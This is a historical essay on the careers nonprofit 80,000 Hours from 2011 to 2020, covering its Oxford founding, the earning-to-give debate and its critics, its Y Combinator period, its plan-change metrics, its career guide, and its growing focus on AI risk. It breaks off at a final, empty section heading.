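# 80,000 Hours from 2011 to 2020: from Oxford student project to a focus on AI risk

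## The Oxford student project and its first argument, 2011 to 2014

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit organisation that advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life. Benjamin Todd, then a student at Oxford, and William MacAskill, a young philosopher there, started it in 2011. It is part of the effective altruism movement. Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others most, and then doing it.

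The movement's first Oxford organisation was Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. The philosopher Toby Ord launched it in November 2009 with MacAskill and Bernadette Young. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* reports that Ord had calculated that if he earned a professor's salary but kept living like a student, he could pay to cure about 42,000 people of blindness, at about £24 each. In *Professor Will MacAskill*, an interview for the University of Oxford, MacAskill recalled 23 members at the launch; within a year there were 64. In his recruiting talk, Ord argued that some charities do perhaps a thousand times as much good as others with the same money. Todd heard the talk as an undergraduate, signed the pledge about a week later, and came to think that careers must differ by similar factors, if only because people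 can choose to work for better or worse charities.

### From High Impact Careers to 80,000 Hours

Todd told the founding story in an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded for its podcast in June 2022. He had been choosing between a job in investment and a doctorate in climate economics, and at a Giving What We Can committee meeting he mentioned that he wanted to give a talk on which careers do the most good. MacAskill had been planning the same talk, so they wrote it together and gave it in February 2011 to 20 or 25 people. MacAskill took the first half, on taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income, which they later called earning to give. Todd took the second half, on research, government policy and advocacy, which he said nobody remembered. Recalling the talk eleven years later, he said that perhaps six people in the room went on to change careers completely, depending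 on how one counts. Three of the listeners, Richard Batty, Matt Gibb and Robbie Shade, formed a group called High Impact Careers with MacAskill that summer.

Around August, MacAskill and others began pushing for the careers group and Giving What We Can to incorporate together as one charity so they could employ staff. Todd, who took charge of the careers group around the same time, hated its name. A helper suggested "70,000 Hours", from the opening line of a paper by MacAskill, and a friend who was a professor of poetry told Todd that 80,000 had a better rhythm. MacAskill then changed the number in his paper to match.

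The group launched publicly on 22 November 2011, when MacAskill appeared on *Today*, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, with the presenter John Humphrys and Ian Hislop, the editor of the satirical magazine *Private Eye*. The group had no website when the invitation came. It wrote one overnight, but too late for listeners who searched for the organisation that morning to find it. On 5 December, seventeen people voted on a name for the joint charity and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" (CEA). The founders had meant CEA to be a legal shell with no public face, but the phrase "effective altruism" caught on and became the movement's name.

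Sources give different founding dates because they refer to different events in this sequence. The EA Forum's history lists a "soft launch" in February 2011, the month of the talk, although the group formed only in the summer. The *Timeline of effective altruism* gives October, roughly when Todd remembers the new name being chosen. 80,000 Hours' notice for the broadcast dates MacAskill's launch of the organisation to November. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd gave the founding year as 2012, probably because the first employee started then.

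### The case for the philanthropic banker

On the day of the broadcast, MacAskill, who still went by Will Crouch, published the argument in *Banking as an ethical career*, on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. He called the strategy "professional philanthropy" and gave three reasons why a banker who donates might do more good than a charity worker.

The first reason is earnings. A banker could make well over £6 million in a career, and half of that would pay for several charity workers. The second is replaceability. If you turn down a charity job, someone else will usually do it, so your impact is only the difference between what you and that person would achieve. The next banker in line, however, would probably have kept the money. Economists and philosophers use the term counterfactual impact for the good that would not have happened without an action. The third reason is freedom to choose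 the cause. A charity worker is tied to the employers who will have her, while a donor can send money anywhere and move it when something better turns up. MacAskill later illustrated how much the choice of cause matters with a comparison quoted in *Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited*: training a guide dog for one blind person costs about $40,000, while curing one person of trachoma, an infection that destroys sight, costs less than $25.

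A commenter on the blog objected that he might be a far better aid worker than banker. "Ben, 80,000 Hours member", presumably Todd, replied with a hypothetical choice between raising funds for Oxfam on £30,000 a year and working as a management consultant. As a consultant, he would earn £100,000 after a few years, and could live on £30,000 and use the other £70,000 to pay for a much better fundraiser than himself. He also argued that if he declined the Oxfam job, somebody only slightly worse would do it.

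At Oxfam's salaries, £70,000 pays for about 2.3 fundraisers. If V is the good that a fundraiser of Ben's ability does in a year, and r is the share of it that the runner-up would have done in his place, then taking the job adds (1 − r)V and donating adds about 2.3V. If the runner-up is 90% as good as Ben, donating does about 23 times as much good as taking the job. If the runner-up is half as good, it does a little under 5 times as much, and if Oxfam would have found nobody, about 2.3 times as much. In this example, donating does more good because of the gap in salaries, and replaceability affects only how much more.

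Both parts, however, assume that money readily turns into good staff. Where capable applicants are scarce, r falls and £70,000 also buys less. 80,000 Hours knew that it was assuming a plentiful supply of them. Its *Today Show* responded to Humphrys, who had asked whether the world would then need no charity workers, by treating the pool of aid workers as more or less constant and noting that people compete fiercely for such jobs. That was reasonable for Oxfam in 2011, but less accurate for the small, specialised organisations that effective altruists went on to found.

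The estimates of lives saved deserve less trust than the structure of the argument. MacAskill wrote that each member of 80,000 Hours could expect to save more than 10,000 lives. Even a banker who gave away £3 million would have to save a life for every £300 to reach that number. A few years later, MacAskill gave the University of Oxford a figure of £2,000 per life, at which £3 million would save 1,500 lives.

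### The hit man and the socialist

The first comment under MacAskill's post came from a reader, Anthony Drinkwater, who introduced himself as a professional hit man and asked whether he could join. He said he would earn ten times what a banker earns and give half of it away. He argued that someone else would do the work if he declined it, that he could fund the very best causes, and that his employers were unlikely to have given to charity otherwise.

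MacAskill replied with the doctrine of double effect, the principle that one may cause a harm as an unintended side effect of pursuing a much greater good. A banker who harms people through the markets doesn't aim at the harm and would gladly make the same money without it, whereas a hit man kills as a means of earning his fee. Drinkwater answered that a drunk driver doesn't aim at harm either. MacAskill responded that the drunk driver isn't pursuing any greater good, so the doctrine doesn't excuse him.

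The doctrine does separate the two jobs, but it is not part of the original argument. Drinkwater was right that the three reasons, taken alone, support both careers equally. One defender of 80,000 Hours in the thread accepted this result, saying that if someone is going to be a hit man anyway, it is better if that person donates. It is also unclear how far a banker's harms are side-effects. When a trade makes money because somebody else loses it, the loss looks much like the means. *Against the common-sense view of ethical careers* (MacAskill, 2011), the paper behind the campaign, made a weaker claim that a lucrative and innocuous career can be better than charity work, and a stronger claim that extended this to morally controversial careers. Drinkwater's objection does not affect the weaker claim.

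Pete Mills criticised the organisation from the left in a debate with Todd and his colleague Sebastian Farquhar, published in the Oxford Left Review's *Issue 7* (2012). Mills thought the organisation only pretended to be neutral about careers, since its calculations nearly always favoured getting rich and giving. He argued that a donor whose gifts rise with company profits acquires an interest in those profits, and so in low taxes and the absence of strikes. He called the result "a toxic political quietism". He also objected to the argument that the job will exist whatever you do, because he thought it assumed there would always be bankers and exploitation, when the purpose of politics is to change such things.

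Todd and Farquhar answered that only half of their members were considering professional philanthropy, and that a doctor can earn well without propping up capitalism. They said "the job will exist" meant only that it exists whether or not you take it. They accepted that a campaign against banking might well abolish the job, but argued that someone who could fund several equally good campaigners would do more for the cause by funding them than by becoming a campaigner. If such campaigners were too scarce to hire, it would be better to become one. Their model was Friedrich Engels, who worked as a factory manager and paid for Karl Marx to write. Mills replied that the double life had driven Engels to illness and breakdown, and that no successful banker today could publicly attack his employer and keep his job.

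They disagreed most deeply about estimation. Mills complained that the precise-looking figures for lives saved hid how uncertain such decisions are. Todd and Farquhar replied that if nobody can estimate the benefits of a career even roughly, a person who wants to make a difference has no grounds for choosing it. Mills then asked what the expected value of the civil rights movement had been, and argued that probabilities cannot capture changes of that kind. Todd and Farquhar's point is a fair answer to someone who rejects comparison altogether, but it doesn't show that anyone had made the comparison well. A method that can estimate the benefits of malaria nets but not those of radical political change will also tend to recommend the nets.

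A commenter under *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist*, an online post of June 2012, restated Mills's case in a form that did not depend on hostility to numbers. The commenter argued that it can be irresponsible to tell a whole safe state not to bother voting, even if it is sensible to tell one friend there. Similarly, political movements need a body of committed people, and a public message that draws many of them into finance could do great harm even though losing one person does almost none. Another commenter replied that 80,000 Hours meant its advice only for the next person to decide, and would change it if it ever moved a large share of some workforce. That reply is adequate for a group of a few dozen members, but less so for a launch on one of the country's biggest radio programmes, because not all listeners would take in the condition.

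### Rooms, interns and shared operations

The organisation had no employees when that debate appeared. CEA's first five staff, including Todd, started in July 2012 on about £15,000 a year, close to the minimum wage. Todd recalls dividing the labour with a friend, Matt, in the way their argument recommended. Matt went to the trading firm Jane Street and became one of CEA's early donors, covering several salaries, while Todd ran 80,000 Hours.

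The first office was a balcony overlooking an Oxford college dining hall, where about 200 people ate at mealtimes. The staff then worked in a library and its canteen for a few months before renting a small room at the back of an estate agent's. Eight or ten people shared the room, the ceiling of the meeting space was too low to stand under, and an early donor who visited asked whether the office was legal.

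Volunteers came from several countries to intern there, and they largely chose their own projects. One spent the summer of 2012 on a long report about moral philosophy as a high-impact career, which 80,000 Hours never published. Another set up what became Animal Charity Evaluators, a separate organisation that still exists. Some of the founders had also wanted 80,000 Hours to host work on threats to humanity's survival, and the staff argued constantly about causes.

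CEA handled operations for both 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. According to *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public record of its errors, this saved months of staff time on registering the charity and taking on employees. But around March 2013 the operations team ran out of capacity. Two interns arrived more than a month late because nobody had finished their visa applications in time, and at the worst point Todd spent about half his working hours on administration. The review covering the year to May 2014 concluded that the team had been too large and had taken on too many interns, who produced blog posts and changed careers in the short run but used up time that staff needed for planning.

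### The retreat from earning to give

By early 2013, MacAskill was adding disclaimers to the case for earning to give. In *Wall St, Charity, and Saving the World*, published that February, again on Practical Ethics (2013), he reported that some members were giving six-figure sums within eighteen months of starting work, but said that earning to give "certainly isn't the only way" to make a big difference. In June, a *Washington Post* article about people who earned to give and a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer together brought more than 10,000 visitors to the 80,000 Hours website in two weeks. 80,000 Hours responded that it thought earning to give was the best path only for "a fraction of people".

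In the same reply, 80,000 Hours responded to David Brooks of the *New York Times*, who had warned that a donor working at a hedge fund would gradually become more like the hedge fund. 80,000 Hours agreed that people drift towards the values of their colleagues, and recommended having altruistic friends and publicly promising to donate. As evidence, it said that people who had recently started on this path seemed to be in no danger, but it admitted that it was still early.

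Despite the disclaimers, staff who went to an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in August 2014 found that many of the people there, who supposedly knew 80,000 Hours best, saw it mainly as the organisation that promotes earning to give. Press coverage contributed to this impression. The organisation had also taken down its old career guide in September 2013, and for a year its website had no summary of its advice to counter that coverage.

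In July 2015, MacAskill admitted in a post for 80,000 Hours that the organisation had at first led with earning to give "very heavily as a marketing strategy", although some of the doubts behind this admission were older. A few days later he explained that he meant they had used it as their standard example and let journalists dwell on it, and that nobody had set out to mislead. He also wrote that the staff used to believe that at least a large proportion of people should earn to give in the long term, so the emphasis was not purely a matter of presentation. This is hard to reconcile with the organisation's list of mistakes, where 80,000 Hours maintains that it always thought a minority should.

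The 2015 post contained a straw poll in which MacAskill asked his colleagues what share of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. The four answers, including his own, were 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. His main reason was that money had become easier to find than people. Effective altruist organisations reported that they lacked talent more than funds, a few donors could already each pay several salaries, and the foundation Good Ventures planned to spend most of its billions within 30 to 40 years. The Oxfam example had relied on a plentiful supply of good applicants, which these employers did not have. He still recommended well-paid jobs such as consulting early in a career, for the skills and contacts. He also thought the share should be higher among people who rank direct cash transfers to the very poor among the best uses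 of a career.

Some people in the movement disagreed with the numbers. Hurford, in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term*, suggested nearer 50%, and perhaps as much as 80%. A contributor to Practical Ethics, in *If you want to do the most good …*, objected that most of MacAskill's reasons concerned the supply of money and none concerned the harm that finance does. She attributed the omission to the replaceability argument, which can excuse any job that somebody else is willing to do.

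Todd conceded a good part of this in his July 2015 post on replaceability. He wrote that the argument shows your true impact is smaller than it looks, but that people had been treating it as close to zero. An employer may find nobody else at the salary, the top candidate may be much better than the second, and the person you displace goes on to do something useful elsewhere. If your true impact is half what it seems, half of a large benefit or a large harm is still large. He added that it is still wrong to shoot a man just before a hit man would have done so. Todd admitted that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented direct impact as typically near zero in its early days, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. He apologised for that and for probably having put some people off working at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours. He still counted replaceability as an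 argument for earning to give, but now considered it relatively weak, behind the flexibility of donations and the talent that some people have for making money.

The correction also went too far. In its 2020 review, 80,000 Hours wrote that the post on earning to give had "created a much stronger meme than we intended". In 2022, Todd said he thought the larger mistake had been seeking press coverage at all, because the people who changed careers came through campus talks, while newspapers mostly left everyone else with a lasting impression.

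80,000 Hours kept earning to give on its list of options and held up Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as one example of it. It told his story on its website and interviewed him on its podcast. After FTX collapsed in November 2022 and prosecutors indicted him, the organisation removed most references to him, tightened its vetting of such stories, and called featuring him a mistake it deeply regretted. It also began to revise what it told readers about the harm a career can do.

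## Y Combinator and the career guide, 2015 to 2016

80,000 Hours published its July 2015 posts on earning to give and replaceability while it was in California, taking part in Y Combinator. Y Combinator is a startup accelerator that gives young companies money and three months of intensive coaching in return for a share of the business. Its alumni include Airbnb, Dropbox and Reddit. In 2013 it made its first grant to a nonprofit, Watsi, which raises money online for medical treatment. Y Combinator says it treats nonprofits almost exactly as it treats companies, but the funding terms differed. According to *Why nonprofits should apply to Y Combinator* (MacAskill, 2017), a company gave up 7% of its equity for $120,000, while a nonprofit got a $100,000 grant and gave up nothing.

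Y Combinator turned down the first application from 80,000 Hours, which Todd dates to about 2014. He then spent most of a year working out what the partners would need to see. Todd says the second application succeeded because 80,000 Hours could point to former users who were doing more good, $200,000 they had donated, and a plan to grow by partly automating its coaching. About 1% of applicants got in.

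Todd also gave the donation as $100,000 when he announced it in August 2015 in 80,000 Hours' *What's it like being a nonprofit in Y Combinator?*. But 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* records only $50,000 from Y Combinator and lists it among the donors who gave between £25,000 and £50,000 in total. At 2015 exchange rates, $50,000 was roughly £32,000, while $100,000 would have put Y Combinator in the next band up. Y Combinator therefore probably gave $50,000, and Todd was probably quoting the standard offer, though 80,000 Hours doesn't explain the difference. Either way, the money was a modest part of the benefit, since MacAskill put the extra cost of coming from Oxford at about $10,000 per founder, which would come to about $40,000 for the four founders named in the application.

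### Three months in Mountain View

The programme began in June. Partners Dalton Caldwell and Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail, met the team every week or two, and Todd could book time with other partners, including Sam Altman, then Y Combinator's president. MacAskill described the partners as clever people who knew almost nothing about an organisation and tested it with rules of thumb: to talk to users, launch early, avoid hiring, and pick a single metric and make it grow by 10% a week. That rate compounds to about 140-fold in a year. Few teams sustain it, but aiming for it makes them drop work that doesn't contribute to growth.

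80,000 Hours dropped its one-to-one advice because Todd reasoned that a team of four or five could advise perhaps 200 people a year, but could in theory reach millions with a website. He ultimately wanted to increase the number of people who changed their career plans. Those changes show up long after somebody reads an article, so from week to week the team tracked the hours that readers spent on the site. The total rose from 50 hours a day at the start of June to 170 in the last week of July, or over 14% a week. Newsletter sign-ups rose from 50 a week to 300. The staff were publishing three or four new pieces a week and had added a career quiz. MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* also came out that summer and got good press, so Y Combinator's coaching doesn't account for all of the growth.

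The programme ended with Demo Day, when each team had two and a half minutes to pitch to investors. 80,000 Hours raised little money and concluded that raising it from other donors took less time per dollar. According to MacAskill, the Y Combinator name helped most with hiring. Jesse Avshalomov, director of growth at the T-shirt company Teespring, heard of 80,000 Hours through Y Combinator's network and joined in August 2016.

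### Judging a young nonprofit by its growth

Todd drew on that summer's experience in 80,000 Hours' *Take the growth approach to evaluating startup nonprofits, not the marginal approach* (November 2015), which argued that many effective altruists were judging young nonprofits the wrong way. They asked how much good a project had done per dollar over the past year, and whether the next dollar would do as much. Todd thought this "marginal approach" suited large, stable organisations. He wanted donors to judge new ones roughly as Y Combinator does, by asking whether the problem is important, whether the team is good and has a solution it can repeat on a much larger scale, and whether the nonprofit's impact is growing fast.

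His reason was that a few very large successes account for most of the good that new projects do, just as they account for most of the profit from startups. Google had no revenue in its first two years. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the best, at first spent more on running itself than it directed to charities. By 2012 it directed about ten dollars for each dollar it spent, which looked good but not exceptional. It was about to partner with Good Ventures, which had thousands of times more money than GiveWell had directed until then. A donor who judged GiveWell by this ratio would have turned it down at the start and undervalued it later.

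Todd also thought such ratios hold organisations back. Giving What We Can reported $8 in donations for every $1 it spent. If its supporters won't let that figure drop, it can never spend more than an eighth of what it expects to raise in the same year, and it has little reason to spend on anything whose benefits come later. He blamed the same way of thinking for groups evaluating themselves too early, and for the surplus of interns in CEA's first years.

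The contrast is less sharp than Todd's title suggests. The full effect of the next dollar includes any increase in the chance of growing, and Todd's actual objection was to using last year's ratio to predict that effect. His examples are also all successes, so they are weak evidence that a donor could have picked them in advance. Todd accepted that growth prospects are harder to judge and that donors who rely on them are easier to fool, and he suggested leaving such bets mainly to people with the time and expertise to assess them. Sempere (2026), in *Grow vs stay small for startup nonprofits*, adds a drawback that Todd mentioned only in passing. In a small team, raising money for expansion takes time from the same scarce talented people who do the work, and this can cancel the gain from growing. 80,000 Hours also stood to benefit from the argument, since it told donors in its own appeal that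 most of the value of a donation lay in the chance to become much bigger.

A more serious objection is that a nonprofit may grow the wrong thing. A company can track revenue, and paying customers are at least some evidence that its product is worth having. A nonprofit has to choose a substitute, and if it must show growth every month, it will tend to choose whatever it can count soonest. MacAskill, who admired Y Combinator, warned that a charity can easily maximise the number of textbooks or small loans it hands out without improving anybody's life. Y Combinator (2016), however, called it a cop-out for nonprofits to say that their missions were too long-term for monthly or quarterly goals.

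### Counting changes of plan

80,000 Hours had a better measure than reading time, the "significant plan change". It counted one when somebody reported that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would increase the good they did over their lifetime. They had to name their old and new paths and say what prompted the switch. In the survey that closed in March 2015, 85 of 218 respondents said they had significantly changed their plans. Staff removed 13 they had already counted and 18 whose answers didn't meet the criteria, which left 54. 80,000 Hours' *Review of program performance May 2015* (2015) gives a total of 188 significant plan changes up to that spring, with about ten more each month.

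The count of significant plan changes measures intentions, and it depends on people's own guesses about what they would have done otherwise and on how hard staff look for changes. 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* (2016) gives yearly counts of 26 for 2013, 74 for 2014 and 353 for 2015, but an earlier count had already reached 107 by April 2014. The figure for the first eleven months of 2016 was 1,414. In its December 2016 annual review, 80,000 Hours (2016) acknowledged that some of the growth came from surveying more of its users.

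In October 2015, staff began rating each plan change 0.1, 1 or 10 by its estimated counterfactual impact, to make it harder to show growth by accumulating small changes. Even so, medium-value changes (rated 1) grew by about 360% in 2016 and high-value changes (rated 10) by about 50%, broadly in line with the objection. A typical medium-value change was someone taking the Giving What We Can pledge or turning towards policy work on a problem that 80,000 Hours ranked highly. Half of the high-value changes were people who had gone to work for effective altruist organisations. 80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes* lists 32 high-value changes for 2015 and 2016 together, and a later review gives 19 for 2016, so the 50% increase was from about 13 people to 19.

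MacAskill said that the "key metric" grew twelvefold in the year after Y Combinator, but the annual total roughly quadrupled between 2015 and 2016, or tripled after weighting. Twelvefold is closer to the rise in the monthly rate, from about ten plan changes in spring 2015 to a weighted 150 in late 2016.

80,000 Hours said the slow growth of high-value changes "could be a worrying trend". Its explanation was that big career changes take several years, so those it recorded in 2016 came from its work in 2014, when it was much smaller. It expected about a tenth of the medium-value changes to become high-value ones in time. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) reports that high-value changes then rose from 19 to 50. This fits the explanation, but the staff credited their shift from introductory material to helping their most engaged readers into particular careers. Halfway through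 2017 they dropped a target of again tripling the weighted total, partly because the projects they had planned for it were better at producing medium-value changes. Both the delay and the focus on the weighted total probably slowed the growth of high-value changes.

### What the guide taught

80,000 Hours had chosen its online career guide as the product to grow. Todd based the guide on a workshop he had been giving. He started writing in February 2016 and finished a first version in May, which had eight articles and more than 20,000 words. He wrote much of it in Chiang Mai, Thailand. Only three of the staff worked in the same place by then, so they had decided to work somewhere warm.

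The guide begins with the reader's own happiness. Todd had reviewed more than 60 studies of job satisfaction and concluded that people overrate high pay and low stress. Niepelt, in *Benjamin Todd's "80,000 Hours"*, summarises Todd's recommendations for what to look for instead: work you are good at, work that helps others, engaging tasks, supportive colleagues, no major drawback such as unfair pay, and a job that fits the rest of your life. On pay, Cheng's reading notes, *80,000 Hours by Benjamin Todd* (2024), cite a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton in which income above about $75,000 a year made little difference to day-to-day happiness. Much of the research on job satisfaction shows what contented workers have in common. This is weaker evidence that choosing a job for those features will make someone content, since contented people may also describe their jobs more favourably.

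Todd's case against "follow your passion" starts from the same findings. The advice depends on people already having a passion that matches a job. But many people are passionate about sport or the arts, where there are few jobs, and people often become more interested in a job as they get good at it and see that it helps others. Readers without a passion therefore needn't wait for one. This opening also suited a guide meant for a wide audience, because it gave readers who had come for their own benefit a reason to care about the chapters on helping others.

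Those chapters cover how much good one person can do and which problems to work on. Clearer Thinking's *80,000 Hours' new Career Guide can help you find a fulfilling career* (2016) reported that the guide recommended looking for problems that are large in scale, neglected and feasible to make progress on. Many people never compare the scale of different problems, and they join fields that are already crowded. 80,000 Hours also turned the three criteria into numerical scores.

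For readers in their twenties, the guide emphasised career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that let a person do more good later. Todd did not yet have the concept when he chose 80,000 Hours over finance and a doctorate. He thinks it might have pushed him towards one of the other two, because their credentials were more obvious, although running an organisation turned out to give him more career capital. A 2015 post on the 80,000 Hours site said that striking achievements can matter as much as a famous employer or a degree. The guide stressed flexible career capital, which is useful in many different careers, and the website ranked consulting and technology entrepreneurship at the top of its list. By the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours had found that some of its most engaged readers were heading for consulting and software jobs, when it thought most of them should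 go straight into work on its top problems, or perhaps to graduate school. It accepted that it had emphasised flexibility too much.

80,000 Hours gave more attention to personal fit, meaning how likely someone is to excel in a particular job, than it had before 2015. It credited this change mostly to conversations with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. When planning a career, it advised people to make exploring their main aim until they were more confident about which options were best, rather than trust their gut or narrow down early.

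The book version, *80,000 hours* (Todd, 2016), presented the guide's advice as the product of five years of research alongside academics at Oxford. The chapter on satisfying work draws on published studies, but the comparisons between problems and between careers rest much more on the organisation's own judgement. In the oral history by 80,000 Hours, Todd said that even basic questions, such as how to compare causes, had still received little rigorous research.

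AI risk had a small place in the guide. 80,000 Hours named work on artificial intelligence as one of the options people don't usually consider, along with earning to give and managing academic research. Its separate 2015 career review of AI safety research had about 8,000 views by the end of 2016, while the guide's first article had 155,000. From October 2016, the staff asked people who had changed their plans which problems they meant to work on, and allowed several answers. Of the 415 who replied, 26% chose AI, fewer than chose economic empowerment in poor countries (37%), health in poor countries (36%) or climate change (32%).

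### Workshops, the newsletter and the book

The workshop on which Todd based the guide took four hours. Peter McIntyre, a doctor who had co-founded Effective Altruism Australia, joined in March 2016 and ran about one workshop a week. He and his colleagues ran 48 that year for more than 2,000 people, most of them at leading universities. A workshop for 30 people immediately produced about three plan changes, as many as about 24 hours of individual advice would have produced. But attendees reported these changes on feedback forms, and after an afternoon with an enthusiastic speaker, they may have reported firmer changes than they went on to make.

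The number of visitors to the website rose from about 514,000 in 2015 to 834,000 in the first eleven months of 2016. Todd had chosen subjects that people search for online, such as the world's biggest problems, and he later counted this among the organisation's greatest successes. Each month about 15,000 people read the guide's first article and 1,500 finished the guide. Between five and ten of those who finished then took the Giving What We Can pledge.

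The newsletter gained 56,000 subscribers in those eleven months, more than twice as many as in all of 2015. In the autumn the staff signed up 10,000 students at twelve universities, mainly at freshers' fairs. Most people who changed their plans, however, had found 80,000 Hours through other people. Among 130 who said how they first heard of it, the most common answers were friends and other effective altruist organisations, and only 2% named media coverage.

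The book, *80,000 Hours* (2016), appeared on 28 November. On 12 December the organisation offered it free and spent £10,000 on Facebook advertising, which brought in more than 15,000 newsletter subscribers at about 67p each. Readers had downloaded over 10,000 copies by the time of the annual review, and the guide remained the organisation's core content until 2019. The launch was more than a month late. Avshalomov, who ran it, had taken longer than expected to settle in. Y Combinator had taught the staff to do one thing at a time, but in October, a little over a year later, they had been trying to do campus sign-ups, workshops and book promotion all at once.

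## How AI risk became the leading recommendation, 2012 to 2020

AI risk is the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe because people misuse it or lose control of it. When the career guide came out as a book in November 2016, only a minority of readers were interested in AI, even among those who had changed their plans. Two years later, 80,000 Hours named AI first among the five problems it focused on, and technical AI safety research and AI policy were among the careers it most wanted people to enter.

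### From interviews to a full profile

The interest in AI risk predated the guide. Carl Shulman, the organisation's Director of Careers Research in early 2012, was also a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI safe. But the posts that 80,000 Hours lists under his name cover topics such as salaries, startups and the odds of becoming prime minister. In December 2012 and January 2013, the staff interviewed Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded to study humanity's long-term prospects. Both interviews were titled as advice on research in general. Posts on the importance of future generations and on influencing the far future came later in 2013.

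In October 2014, 80,000 Hours told readers that research into the risks of AI was "taking off" and asked anyone who wanted to contribute to get in touch. It published its first career review of AI safety research in December 2015 and its first full profile of AI risk in April 2016. The profile was one of seven published that month, including ones on global health, factory farming and smoking. That summer, 80,000 Hours added a reading list for students by the AI researcher Jan Leike.

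The shift towards AI risk sped up in 2017. In June Miles Brundage of FHI published a guide to careers in AI policy and was the first guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which started that month. In October Todd published an article on future generations and another, *The case for reducing existential risks*, on threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. In 2018 the organisation set out its priority problems and "priority paths", the few careers it ranked highest. It also began writing "key ideas" pages, which replaced the career guide as its main introduction in 2019.

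80,000 Hours staff were interested in AI risk by 2013 and recommended work on it as one option by the end of 2015. In 2017 and 2018, they reorganised their advice around AI risk and a few related problems.

### Why future people matter to the argument

Todd's 2017 articles drew on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. The argument starts from the premise that a person's life matters equally whenever it is lived. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Most actions today have effects that fade or that nobody can foresee over centuries. But extinction is permanent, so lowering the chance of it affects everybody who might live later.

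Suppose 100 billion people will live in the future if humanity avoids extinction. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 100,000 future lives in expectation. Some philosophers object that a person who is never born has lost nothing, so extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills. Others accept the value of future lives but distrust any decision that depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake, because nobody can tell whether a project lowers the risk by one in a million or one in a billion.

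Longtermism supports work on engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, since any of the three could end humanity's future. 80,000 Hours published profiles of all three in the same month. To choose between problems, it used the career guide's three criteria of scale, neglectedness and solvability.

### AI risk against global health

The three criteria fit together as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (% of the problem solved by 1% more resources) × (% more resources that a dollar buys)

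The first term is scale, the second solvability and the third neglectedness. 80,000 Hours scored each logarithmically, with two points for every factor of ten, and added the scores instead of multiplying the terms. A problem one point ahead of another was therefore about three times as good a use of an extra dollar, and one four points ahead was a hundred times as good.

AI risk came top of the scored list, and figures that 80,000 Hours published about AI and about health in poor countries give a rough idea of why. In its health profile, 80,000 Hours wrote that around ten million people in poorer countries die each year of illnesses that can be prevented or managed very cheaply, which adds up to a billion deaths over a century if nothing improves. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* quotes an older estimate by 80,000 Hours of "something like 10%" for the chance of a severe, even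 existential, AI catastrophe within 100 years. If every such catastrophe killed all 7.5 billion people then alive, the expected toll would be 750 million. This overstates the toll, since the estimate also covers lesser disasters, but the two problems still come out at about the same size before counting future generations.

AI risk and health in low-income countries differ in how neglected they are. 80,000 Hours put total funding for research on the risks of superintelligent machines at "well under $10 million a year". Health spending in low-income countries was about $100 per person, adjusted for purchasing power, or about $65 billion for roughly 650 million people. That is 6,500 times as much, which gives AI risk a lead of between seven and eight points on neglectedness.

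Solvability, however, favours global health. Cheap treatments had helped to more than halve the death rates from several of these diseases in 60 years, while nobody could show that any research had made advanced AI safer. Some health programmes also achieve far more than the average for the same money. At MacAskill's figure of £2,000 (about $3,000) per life saved, $10 million a year for a century would save about 330,000 people. To match that, the same money spent on AI research would have to remove about one part in 2,300 of the risk. Counting 100 billion future people as well reduces the required share to about one part in 32,000.

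The comparison therefore depends mostly on two guesses, the 10% and the share of the risk that research can remove. Under longtermism, research can remove a much smaller share and still compare well, but it must remove some. *Why I’m skeptical about unproven causes and you should be*, an essay from within effective altruism, objected to this kind of reasoning because rough cost-effectiveness estimates for speculative causes rely on common sense, which has a bad track record in such cases, and are prone to common biases. The essay recommended giving to proven charities unless a donation to something else would teach the donor about its impact.

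AI's lead in neglectedness was also temporary, since each tenfold rise in funding takes two points off the score. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reported that MIRI and FHI each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and that Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research grants in the field.

### Srinivasan's criticism

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* in the London Review of Books in September 2015, under the title "Stop the Robot Apocalypse". Despite the title, most of her criticism was about politics. She thought effective altruism took the world as given and looked for the best small change an individual could make, while ignoring the institutions that keep people poor. Like Pete Mills in 2012, she doubted that anyone could calculate the expected value of radical political change, and gave the example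 of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. She thought a movement that relies on such calculations will tend to leave existing power structures alone.

Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, gave the best reply in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016). He pointed out that he is neither a community nor a state and can decide only what he himself will do. A person in that position can reasonably ask how to do the most good, and the answer may be political action. 80,000 Hours had made a similar point two months before the review, in a post titled "Effective altruists love systemic change".

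McMahan's reply answers the charge of individualism well but doesn't solve the problem of estimation. The turn to AI makes that problem more serious, because an organisation that assigns a 10% probability to a catastrophe from machines nobody has built can't exclude revolutions on the grounds that their effects are too hard to estimate. It needs a substantive reason to think that research on AI risk is a better choice. 80,000 Hours had some, such as how few people worked on AI risk, but these were judgements that a socialist could dispute and that arithmetic could not settle. From 2017 it also recommended AI policy, which at least sent people to work on how governments use their power.

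### Priority paths in place of consulting

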